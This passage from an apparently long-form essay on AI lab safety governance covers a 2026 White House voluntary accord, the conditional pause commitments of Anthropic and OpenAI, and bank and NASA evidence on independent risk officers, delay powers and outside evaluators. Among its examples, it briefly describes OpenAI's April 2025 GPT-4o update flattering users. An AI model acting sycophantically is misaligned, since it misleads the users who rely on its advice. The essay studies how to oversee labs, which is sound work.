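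The fourth layer could matter most to a safety team, because it would let internal reviewers reach directors without relying on a sympathetic executive like Facebook's Chris Cox. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

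A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on dates with the six companies on December 3. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

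On this schedule a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have also set no date by which the auditors must finish. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though a company that missed one would be embarrassed and might displease the administration.

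OpenAI had already begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover how to settle disputes, what conflicts of interest assessors must disclose, and when they can publish. They may resolve some of the questions that the three dismissed safety researchers raised about contact with outside evaluators, but they do not require the assessors' consent for a release.

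### Why executives keep the last word

Neither the accord nor any of these laws requires a lab to get the agreement of its safety staff, an outside auditor or an independent director before releasing a model. They also don't require independent directors to approve the dismissal of a safety officer, whereas the 2019 privacy order requires this for Facebook's compliance officers. A lab can also overrule its safety team without telling the public.

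Anthropic has given the fullest argument for keeping such decisions inside the company. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

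Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its main competitors have made such a case for their own models, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but may not wait. A model counts as highly capable here only if it could do something like replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

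Anthropic will often lack the evidence to tell which situation it is in, and it admits that it may not know enough about other companies. None of the promises to delay would apply in a close race where nobody can verify anyone else's precautions, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm what had happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company called for labs and governments to slow development together when safety falls behind, and for public institutions to test models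 before release.

Anthropic likewise thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether every relevant developer's case for a model's safety is good enough. Both companies therefore accept that someone else might reasonably make this judgment, provided their competitors have to submit to it too.

Competition is a serious reason for a company not to promise that it will stop regardless of what its rivals do. It is a much weaker reason to let the chief executive choose the people who advise on stopping, or to have outside reviewers comment only after the decision. An independent committee could also take competitors into account and still conclude that a particular model should ship.

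## Arrangements that would give an AI safety team authority

Banks and NASA have tried, with mixed results, to give their risk and safety staff the kind of authority that safety teams at AI labs lack. The table lists nine arrangements a lab could adopt and the documented problem each one addresses.

| Arrangement | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exchange rate | Sets in advance how much growth the company will give up for a given reduction in harm | Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model until it no longer reduced visits |
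| Burden of proof on whoever wants to ship | Requires evidence of safety before launch | Zuckerberg reportedly allowed cosmetic-surgery filters partly because he had seen no data showing harm |
| Power to delay, with appeal to the board | Holds a launch until directors can consider it | OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' unease |
| Separate reporting line | Lets safety staff answer to someone outside product and public policy | Facebook's policy staff could stop ranking proposals |
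| Protection from dismissal | Requires independent directors to approve the firing of senior safety staff | Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had good reason to fire three safety researchers |
| Guaranteed budget | Provides staff and computing power that the team can use without asking | OpenAI's leaders reportedly turned down the superalignment team's requests for chips |
| Long holdouts | Measure effects over months or years | Short tests could make quality rules look more costly than they were |
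| Written reasons for every overruling | Record who refused a proposal and why | No public record explains why Instagram's head did not approve a classifier for posts that made teens compare their looks |
| Protected route to outside evaluators | Sets out whom staff may contact and what they may share | OpenAI was still developing its rules for working with METR, according to the researchers it fired |

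### Agreeing on a price beforehand

Under a fixed exchange rate between growth and harm, a change needs no special permission to launch if it prevents enough harm per unit of lost growth. Instagram's growth team projected that private accounts for teens would prevent about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each monthly teen user lost. Meta would have launched the change if it had already agreed to give up one user to prevent 1,000 such interactions, but not if the agreed rate had been one user for 2,000.

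People would still argue about the rate, but they would do it before they knew whose product would lose. An executive who wanted a rate that gave little weight to safety would have to defend it as a general policy. Meta's limit for its scam-advertising team, by contrast, capped only the cost of safety work.

Staff can game a fixed cutoff. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied bank lending decisions that depended entirely on data a computer could score. The loan officers, whose pay depended on loan volume, increasingly entered the same application several times until it passed the cutoff. Loans that took extra attempts were more likely to default.

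An AI lab could make the same mistake without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a noisy safety test. If engineers adjust the model slightly and test it ten times, with independent results, it has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once. The safety team should therefore run the tests itself and count every attempt.

An exchange rate also leaves out any harm that nobody measures. Long holdouts can help, because a lab that keeps some users on an older model for six months can see whether the newer one makes people more dependent on it or worse at judging advice. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after GPT-6 Astra, so the model being tested would often be replaced before the holdout ended. The results would mostly help the lab set a better rate for later releases. Holdouts are unsuitable for a danger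 such as help with biological weapons, because the lab would have to wait for the harm to occur.

### Who has to prove what

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage, and managers refused. The engineers had to try to prove the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it, relying instead on software designed for debris 400 times smaller.

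The board believed that people who run dangerous operations should have to show that they are safe, and it wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof." An AI lab that adopted the board's rule would not launch a model merely because nobody had demonstrated a problem.

A rule requiring proof of safety can fail if the organization grants too many exceptions, as NASA did with the space shuttle. NASA's records listed 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

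The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. It alone would grant waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, according to Warwick's report for FlightGlobal.

A rule requiring proof of safety would need to list specific harms and set a standard of evidence for each, because no lab can prove that a chatbot will never harm any of several hundred million users. The rule would also have to cover features already in use. If it applied only to new launches, it could hurt the safety team, whose own fixes, such as demoting content or lowering a ranking weight, would count as launches. Facebook's integrity staff often had to prove the value of changes to a feed that no one had to defend.

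### A power to delay

A European mortgage lender provides unusually good evidence for requiring a second person's approval. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, examined about 76,000 mortgage applications that the lender received from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers could approve safer loans alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary and was blamed if too many loans defaulted.

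Berg compared applications just above and just below the bank's threshold for review, and also used a May 2009 change in the threshold. Involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half. Some officers altered their figures to avoid a review, so Berg checked the result using their original entries.

The risk managers approved about 80 percent of the cases they saw. Suppose 50 of 1,000 risky applicants would default. Refusing 200 applicants halves the default rate only if 30 of those 50 are among them. The managers may have been that accurate, but the officers may also have prepared better applications because they knew someone would check them. In slides for a talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The church rarely rejected a candidate, but the advocate's presence was enough to keep the process honest.

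A veto that nobody uses can still deter unsafe decisions, but it can also go unused because people are afraid to use it. NASA initially told the board investigating the loss of the space shuttle Columbia that any employee could stop an operation over the slightest sign of a problem. The board found that the safety staff assigned to the mission had been largely silent. To distinguish deterrence from fear, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers asked for changes and whether they got them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will not even disclose whether it has ever halted a release.

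The comparison with mortgages has limits. The bank saw thousands of cases and learned within two years which borrowers had defaulted. An AI safety team reviews a few major releases a year, and if it stops one, it may never find out what would have happened.

NASA's experience is closer to a lab's, because each launch is a large and unusual decision. Michael Griffin, then the agency's administrator, described one dispute in *The Role of Governance*, written around 2007. Program managers had decided to launch the shuttle mission STS-121, but officials outside the program appealed because they worried that foam would come off the fuel tank again. The appeal reached Griffin because nobody below him could settle it. He thought the process worked well. The shuttle flew in July 2006 and returned safely, although one safe flight does not prove that the risk was acceptable.

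The appeal should go to the board because an AI company's chief executive usually has a stronger interest in launching than an independent director does. A time limit on holds would address OpenAI's worry that advisers might "filibuster." For example, the head of safety could hold a model for 14 days, after which it would ship unless the independent directors extended the delay.

A board safety committee's authority depends on having directors who can refuse the founder. At a company like Meta, where the founder is the controlling shareholder, those directors would need the kind of protection from removal that the FTC's 2019 order gave members of the privacy committee.

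Formal independence may still not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. But firing a chief executive is an extreme step, and directors might find it much easier to delay one model's release by a few weeks.

Any delay also gives rivals time to get ahead. A lab that makes five major releases a year and holds each for two weeks could lose up to 70 days. The loss would be smaller if the safety team began testing before the model was finished, or used its power only once or twice. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back about a month, which suggests that a leading lab can survive an occasional delay. A long series of delays would be harder to withstand unless competitors faced the same rule. The power should not apply to safety fixes or to the withdrawal of a bad update, because delaying those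 would prolong the harm.

### What banks learned about independent risk officers

A safety manager who reports to the head of product may have to oppose the launches of the person her promotion depends on. A public policy department also has conflicts of interest, as Facebook's did. Many banks try to avoid such conflicts by appointing a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the company.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together these companies held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score combined six measures:

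- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They also had less "tail risk," the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6 percent less tail risk in those two years. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4 and 13.2 percent, depending on the method. The average fall on those days was 4.7 percent, so a risk department that scored one standard deviation higher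 went with a fall of about 4.1 to 4.4 percent.

These results don't prove that strong risk officers made banks safer, since a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole pattern, but conceded that the two explanations were very hard to separate.

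The study also does not show which of the six features a lab should copy. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, and found no statistically significant link between either one and changes in tail risk within the same bank.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a cleaner test. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below.

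The study found no effect of risk oversight functions on bank risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes an updated version of the study, which ran 120 versions of the test. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, significantly higher in 14 percent and not clearly different in the rest. The evidence on chief risk officers is thinner than the evidence on committees because too few banks were close to the $50 billion limit to compare those on either side of it.

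Both studies could be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured what happened when a law made banks create the post. A bank can satisfy such a law by hiring someone whom nobody has to listen to. Alternatively, Ellul and Yerramilli may mostly have measured the difference between cautious and reckless banks. Either way, the internal safety teams that six US companies have promised to form by December 31, 2026, may change little if the companies do no more than create them.

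A powerful risk officer can also end up supporting risk-taking. Kim Pernell and colleagues studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. By then risk managers had begun to present themselves as able to increase profits for a given amount of risk. The paper, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), also suggests that appointing a risk officer made other managers feel freer to take risks, because managing risk was now someone else's job. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades in 2012.

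A safety team at an AI lab could change in the same way if it came to see its job as getting models approved. Paying its senior reviewers a fixed salary, as Berg's bank did, would reduce one incentive to approve them. If the lab's other employees own valuable shares, that salary would have to be very high to compete.

### Protecting jobs and budgets

If independent directors had to approve firing senior safety staff, someone other than the staff's managers would hear the evidence. The directors could still let the company fire someone who had leaked secrets or mistreated colleagues. The 2019 order gives Facebook's privacy compliance officers this protection, but nobody has measured its effect on their decisions.

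The Columbia board admired a stronger form of job security in the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, whose director serves for at least eight years. The program's reactors had run for a combined 5,500 years or more without a reactor accident. The program also trained people intensively and insisted on hearing minority opinions, so the director's long term is only part of the reason for this record.

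A company can get around this protection without firing anyone. Facebook ended the civic integrity team's independence by moving its members into other groups. The requirement for the directors' consent would therefore have to cover reorganizations, transfers and large cuts to the team as well as dismissals.

Funding can also undermine a safety office's independence, though less visibly. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, Congress told NASA to create separate safety offices, but the programs those offices oversaw helped pay for them. The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 asked for an independent safety office. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found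 much the same problem in 2003 and recommended that NASA headquarters fund the technical authority directly.

At an AI lab, computing power matters as much as money. A share of the lab's current computing power, which the safety team could schedule itself, would be a stronger guarantee than OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team. Managers could still assign the team the slowest chips or withhold access to the newest model, so the guarantee would also have to cover chip speed and model access.

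### Central and embedded teams

People who favor embedding safety staff in product teams argue that embedded staff learn about plans early and can fix problems themselves. Those who favor a central team reply that embedded staff answer to the managers they are supposed to challenge. Facebook had both integrity engineers inside News Feed and a separate civic team.

Research on responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as bias and misuse, supports part of each argument. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study, found that product managers held authority over products. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only at the end, for example after training a model but before releasing it, when addressing a serious objection would require expensive rework. Ethics staff responded by building easy-to-use automated tools or by arguing that their changes would improve the product.

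Embedding can also be so informal that nobody has time for the work. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of the 26 people interviewed did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs.

NASA tried two ways of giving safety authority to engineers who were close to the technical work but independent of the programs. After the Columbia report, it gave selected engineers "technical warrants," making them responsible for the safety requirements of a particular system or discipline. Headquarters paid for this work, and the engineers had the same standing as program managers on questions of human safety. Within about a year, a new administrator, Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments, which did the daily technical work but reported to him separately from the programs.

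Griffin's version was less independent than the board's proposal in that the engineers who reviewed a design might work beside those who had produced it. But the reviewers knew the hardware, and a program manager could not overrule them on safety requirements. Similarly, each risk manager at Berg's bank worked regularly with the same branches but sat in a central office and did not share the loan officers' incentives.

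A lab could likewise embed people to find and fix problems while a separate group decides whether the result is good enough. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed a more elaborate division in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which adapts a model used in banking. Product and research teams manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Schuett argues for the auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

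An auditor could tell directors that the launch tests left out sycophancy, or that managers had refused the safety team's requests for chips. But she would normally judge how well the process worked and leave the decision about a particular model to others. The White House accord calls for similar layers of checking, but its first deadline is still weeks away, so there are no results yet.

### Written reasons and outside evaluators

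Requiring executives to explain in writing why they overruled the safety team would make it harder for them to dismiss its concerns without thinking. The next team to raise the problem would also know what evidence it needed. But such explanations can become empty, as they did at NASA, where some of the shuttle's hazard reports justified a risk with phrases such as "based on experience from previous flights." After a mission before the Columbia accident lost foam, NASA kept flying on the basis of an analysis that a senior manager later called "lousy."

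At Instagram, two researchers wrote a note endorsing a decision they privately thought was terrible. An executive who overrules a safety team should therefore write the explanation personally, and the team's original recommendation should go to the directors unedited. Lawyers will worry, realistically, that a future plaintiff could use these documents, but without them directors may not hear about a serious disagreement until something has gone wrong.

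Outside evaluators can look for what a company has missed. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, independently checks US Air Force rockets and certifies in writing that they are ready to launch. The Columbia board reported that 2.9 percent of these launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. Air Force and commercial launches may have used different rockets and carried different payloads, so the outside checks may explain only part of the gap.

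Evaluators limited to a fixed list of questions can also leave a misleading impression. Before the shuttle flew again, NASA had an outside group check whether it had followed the Columbia board's recommendations. Seven members warned in Crippen, Daniel and colleagues' *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time did not give "a comprehensive picture" of NASA's effort.

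AI evaluators therefore need to be free to ask their own questions, and employees need to know which questions they may answer. A lab could name approved evaluators and list the few kinds of information that staff must withhold, such as model weights and customers' data. Employees who followed those rules would be safe from punishment. The lab could still defeat the arrangement by approving only friendly evaluators or by giving them access too late.

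### Two decisions replayed under three rules

The following is reasoning rather than evidence about how a fixed exchange rate, a power to delay with appeal to the board, and a reversed burden of proof might have changed two decisions described earlier.

In April 2020 Zuckerberg declined to remove downstream MSI, the boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they spread, from all content. He would not accept a material loss of MSI in exchange for less misinformation. Suppose Facebook had agreed the year before to accept a 1 percent loss of MSI for every 5 percent cut in views of misinformation. A change that cut those views by 10 percent in a test would then have launched if it reduced MSI by 1.5 percent, but not if it reduced MSI by 3 percent. The published accounts don't give the real figures. Daily users would also have been a fairer measure of the loss to Facebook than MSI.

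A power to delay launches would have done very little, because the boost was already running. The integrity team could have appealed Zuckerberg's refusal to the board, but he controlled the company.

Reversing the burden of proof could have mattered most if the rule had covered existing features. The News Feed team would have had to show that the boost did not spread harmful posts. Facebook's own tests on civic and health content suggested that it did, so the team would probably have had to narrow the boost or ask for a waiver. If the rule had covered only new launches, the integrity team would still have had to show that the boost was harmful, much as it had to in reality.

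An exchange rate between harm and popularity would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the harm would have counted as zero and the update's popularity as a benefit.

A power to delay looks much more useful here. A head of safety could have held the update for two weeks while researchers worked out what was bothering the expert testers. If the testers' warning was as vague as OpenAI described, she might not have thought it serious enough to justify a delay. The clearer warning that the New York Times reported would have made a delay more likely. Waiting would have done little harm, since users already had a version of GPT-4o that they liked.

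With the burden of proof reversed, the result would have depended on which harms the team that wanted to launch had to test for. Staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, and a reasonable test for it might well have caught the problem. But if no such test had been required, the update could have passed every test and still made the model flatter its users.
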